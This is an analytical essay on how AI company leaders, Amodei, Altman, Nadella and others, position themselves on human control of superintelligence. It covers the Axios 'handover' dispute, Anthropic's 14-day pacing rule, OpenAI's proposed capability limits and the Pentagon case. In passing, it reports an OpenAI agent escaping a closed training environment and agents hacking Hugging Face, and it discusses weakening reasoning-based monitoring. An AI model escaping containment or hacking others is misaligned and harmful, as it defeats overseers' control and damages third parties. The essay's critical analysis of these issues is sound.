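Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, also wrote that humanist superintelligence would help "support and grow human roles, not take them away". Yet Fortune summarised a forecast of his in a headline as 18 months until AI automates all white-collar work. The headline ran beside Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Headlines often drop qualifications, and someone can forecast a change without wanting it. But if Suleyman expects anything close to that much automation, he needs to explain which human roles Microsoft's products will support.

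Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in September 2026 that advanced AI must remain under human control. He also called for broader access to AI and for businesses to have more control over AI models (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). Control by a business is different from control by the people who work there or deal with it. A bank with complete control over its model could stop its loan officers from reviewing the model's decisions. Nadella's position also suits Microsoft, which sells to many businesses.

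### The dispute of November 2026

Axios started the dispute on 25 November with a report about Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, cited people familiar with the company's internal discussions, who described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also described a slide, several years old and revealed in a lawsuit, that presented Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

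Executives at other companies had been criticising this view for weeks. At the start of November, Altman wrote on X that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". According to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*, he also opposed a future in which people perform whatever tasks AI systems consider worth rewarding. In 2024, Amodei had described an economy much like that, so Altman was probably thinking of him.

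Altman also told the New York Times' DealBook Summit that gradually handing society's future to AI was a "terrible idea", Castro reports. He said that telling people AI would cure cancer but they would lose all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". In that sentence, Wang names no decision that Meta would keep away from its own AI.

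Amodei answered the Axios report the same day, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei called handing government to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used about handover. He compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a ruler with central power could make decisions more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. His view of letting AI complete particular tasks was "mixed", and he said that companies might have to slow or stop some deployments to give people time to adapt to job losses.

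He then accused some unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeat slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without making their products any different (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). According to Constantin, Suleyman sided with him against the slogans. Axios stood by its reporting.

Amodei's denial and the Axios report could both be true, because the report was largely about what some of his employees believe and he was answering for himself. His criticism of his rivals is partly fair, but Anthropic doesn't clearly meet the same standard. It sells Claude Code, in which people delegate more to the AI than they do in its chat products, and Amodei said that all the AI companies are building products that automate increasingly complex work. His views on who should govern are very similar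 to Altman's.

His distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but people could lose control without anyone handing the government to AI. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe wouldn't require a handover either, and Ball points out that people could become powerless while still voting.

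Elon Musk's position is the most divided. He has said for more than a decade that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", which implies they would be well looked after but have no say in important decisions. He also wants brain implants to help people keep up, has backed calls for greater caution this year, and owns a company that trains large AI models. These views don't strictly contradict each other, since someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable might want both to build it and to protect people from it. But they make it hard to predict what he would give up to keep people in charge. When Amodei published his denial, Musk reposted it with the one-word comment "Interesting."

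### Whether Amodei's denial is convincing

Mills lists several earlier remarks in which Amodei seemed to favour giving AI more authority. His own distinction is a good way to sort them:

| When | What Amodei said | Governing or completing a task? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, in an essay | In one possible economy, AI systems would distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people | Governing |
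| November 2024 | AI systems will lead research projects and order people around | A task, but with people taking orders |
| February 2026 | It is desirable to give AI control in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" | Depends on the case |
| February 2026 | Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first | A task, but one that includes deciding to kill |

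Amodei's remark about life-critical cases sounds worse on its own than alongside his other statements. He has also said that people will often want to "stay in charge" even when they make worse decisions than AI would. He may well have been thinking of cases like driving, where everyone wants fewer deaths. But deciding who gets the last bed in an intensive-care ward is also life-critical, and depends partly on whose life or recovery should count for more. His distinction doesn't settle who should make that decision.

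The remark about research was a prediction, and he may not have wanted it to come true. The economy in his 2024 essay is the hardest to reconcile with his denial, because AI systems would decide who gets what, which is a large part of governing. But he offered it as one possibility, and added that the systems' choices could be derived from human values.

Williams doesn't believe the denial. He argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Straits Times notes that Amodei didn't address his previous remarks when he replied to Axios. Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, disagrees with Williams about Amodei. He found that the denial matches the other public statements by Amodei that he knows of. The closest thing to an exception he found was a 2023 slide, which he doubts went through full corporate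 approval. He also thinks that "top AI executives" in the Axios report largely means OpenAI.

Mowshowitz is more persuasive about what Amodei has said he wants, but Williams's mention of other leaders is more useful for predicting what Anthropic will do, since a chief executive can't build or control superintelligence by himself. Mowshowitz also thinks most AI companies know that handover is unpopular and not a good solution, but have no better plan. If he is right, Amodei and Altman could both sincerely oppose handover while running companies whose work leads to it.

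### Using AI to build AI

How much AI development companies leave to AI is a good test of their intentions, because automating it gives them a large advantage but makes the result harder for people to control. According to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, quoted in The Straits Times, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September, and each new Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next". AI writes most of the code at the other leading companies too.

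People can have the final say over code they didn't write, so the 90 per cent figure doesn't prove that they have lost control. But it does make having the final say harder. If Anthropic's engineers still write as much code as they used to, the company now produces at least ten times as much, and somebody has to review the AI-written code or trust it unreviewed.

Amodei acknowledged on 25 November that "we may want limits" on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models create better versions of themselves. He said he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another fully autonomously. Häggström (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Amodei has since offered a specific limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making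 future models more capable.

Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate. When Amodei first called for companies to "pace the frontier" in September, Häggström compared the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thought the driver needed to stop, and understood Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50. After reading about the 14 days, he revised his estimate of Amodei's proposed speed to 85.

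The numbers support him. If Claude went through six more generations after self-improvement took off, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, because Anthropic could keep using the previous model during each wait. If that model were 80 per cent as useful for research as the new one, each wait would set the company back less than three days. Amodei does call the wait an experiment and "a first small step", and a company that has learned to wait 14 days could later wait 100. The wait also gives staff some time to find problems with a model before they rely on it. But it slows the company so little that it doesn't yet show what Anthropic would give up.

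OpenAI reports a larger sacrifice. It says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, after one of its AI agents escaped from a closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this came "at a real competitive cost". This is the right kind of evidence, although OpenAI is describing its own conduct and stopped only after the escape. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's autonomous agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

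On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but also that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

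They suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every word that actually came next a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. At one in five, its perplexity would be 5, so a lower score is better. A shared number would make it harder for companies to argue about whether they had reached a threshold. But perplexity doesn't measure how much authority a company gives its model. Two models could have the same score even if one only answers questions and the other pays invoices and hires staff.

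Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the present, since no limit has been set yet, but it is too harsh on the idea itself. The insurers in the earlier example needed a rule that bound them both, and OpenAI is asking for a rule of that kind.

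OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, had warned in September that reading a model's reasoning was becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. If both are right, OpenAI may soon reach the first threshold and be able to show whether it would accept a limit.

In September, Altman publicly agreed with Amodei that they needed to pace frontier AI development, and he told the UN Security Council that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, continued to release advanced models after these calls, according to a Washington Post report cited by Free Press Journal. Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in October, and both had successors by November. Companies could slow down and still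 release some models, but without an agreed pace nobody can tell whether they have slowed down.

They have done more to let outsiders examine their work, which Altman also supported in September. Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, access similar to an employee's. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four outside organisations to assess it from within. OpenAI explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that they publish independently, but that it can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The outsiders can't stop anything under either arrangement, but they could reveal whether a company is keeping its promises.

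### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has faced much more serious consequences for seeking limits on what the military may do with Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

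According to Semafor, the White House was looking for a way to calm things down until the news site The Information obtained a memo in which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, attacked OpenAI and called President Trump a petty dictator. The leak made the administration more willing to carry out its threat to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could badly damage the company's business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, reported on 6 March that Amodei had apologised for the memo and confirmed the designation.

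Courts have disagreed about the government's actions. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

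This is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about those two uses, because it could have avoided the dispute by accepting the government's terms. But Amodei has also said that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons, so his objection to them must depend on circumstances that could change, rather than on a principle that a machine should never decide to fire.

The dispute also set two kinds of human control against each other, the government's and the developer's. One critic quoted by Semafor complained that Claude has a "policy bias" that comes from Anthropic's constitution for the model and from the company's culture and people. The critic didn't want the defence company Lockheed Martin to design weapons with it. The complaint has some merit, since nobody elected Anthropic to decide what the American military may do. But a supplier can normally refuse a contract,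 and a government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else.

Declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk went much further than that. Marcus, in *The whole thing was a scam*, calls the designation absurd and punitive, and writes that the government favoured a rival that accepted "pretty similar terms" and had given more in campaign contributions. If he is right about the terms, Anthropic wasn't the only company to insist on limits, and politics would explain more of the dispute than disagreement about human control. Marcus was writing an opinion piece, but he is also critical of Amodei, whom he accuses of often overhyping things.

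### Commercial and political motives

Amodei and Altman have financial reasons to sound reassuring. Anthropic went public the week before Axios published its report, and its shares dipped below their listing-day price on the day the report came out. Fortune (2026) reported in August that both men had softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Amodei had once predicted that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, but now described it as multiplying what people produce. He might have changed his mind for good reasons, since unemployment figures so far show little effect from AI, but the newer message is also the one that investors and the public prefer.

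Opposing handover also has political benefits for AI leaders. Mills reports that some of them are privately frustrated by talk of giving decisions to machines because they fear it is feeding a backlash. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God gave dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents". Altman would therefore have a reason to speak against handover whether or not he believed what he was saying.

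A motive isn't proof of bad faith, however. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) disputes the claim that companies warn about dangerous AI to raise their share prices or get rid of competitors, pointing out that the same leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Researchers with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

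Alexander argues convincingly that the leaders believe their warnings, but if they do, their conduct is harder to defend. The forum user So8res argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. According to So8res, Amodei changed the subject in September when Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. That same month Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" it could. If the company's leaders agree with Hubinger, a 14-day wait is a very small response.

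### What the public wants

Amodei says legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replies that any such process would first decide whether to build a technology meant to replace human labour, and that nobody has voted to build it. Anthropic once helped bring together about 1,000 Americans to suggest changes to Claude's constitution, but Lovely dismisses such exercises as little more than market research because the company decides what to do with the answers.

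When CBS asked Amodei in September whether he would give the technology to the government, he worried that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He preferred some kind of joint oversight by several democracies, which he thought would take years to arrange. His worry is reasonable, but Lovely notes that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. Democracies normally regulate or ban an invention after it is built rather than vote on it beforehand, and this works only if they still have the power to control it.

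Polls give a rough idea of how people might vote. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 was titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Castro reports that recent polling found broad support for greater oversight, and mentions a survey USC Annenberg released in November. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey earlier in the year, 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, and 77 per cent worried that AI data centres would raise electricity costs.

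Someone can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without having a view on superintelligence. People who think AI is developing too fast may still want to use it. In the AP-NORC poll, 21 per cent of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. This use is close to what Karnofsky meant by a tool, because people get advice from the AI but still decide how to vote.

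Pollsters could learn more by asking separately who should do the work and who should have the final say. They might ask whether an AI should choose which ambulance answers each call if that would save lives, and whether it should choose which hospital to close. Many people might want the AI to send the ambulances but want someone they can vote out to decide about the hospital.
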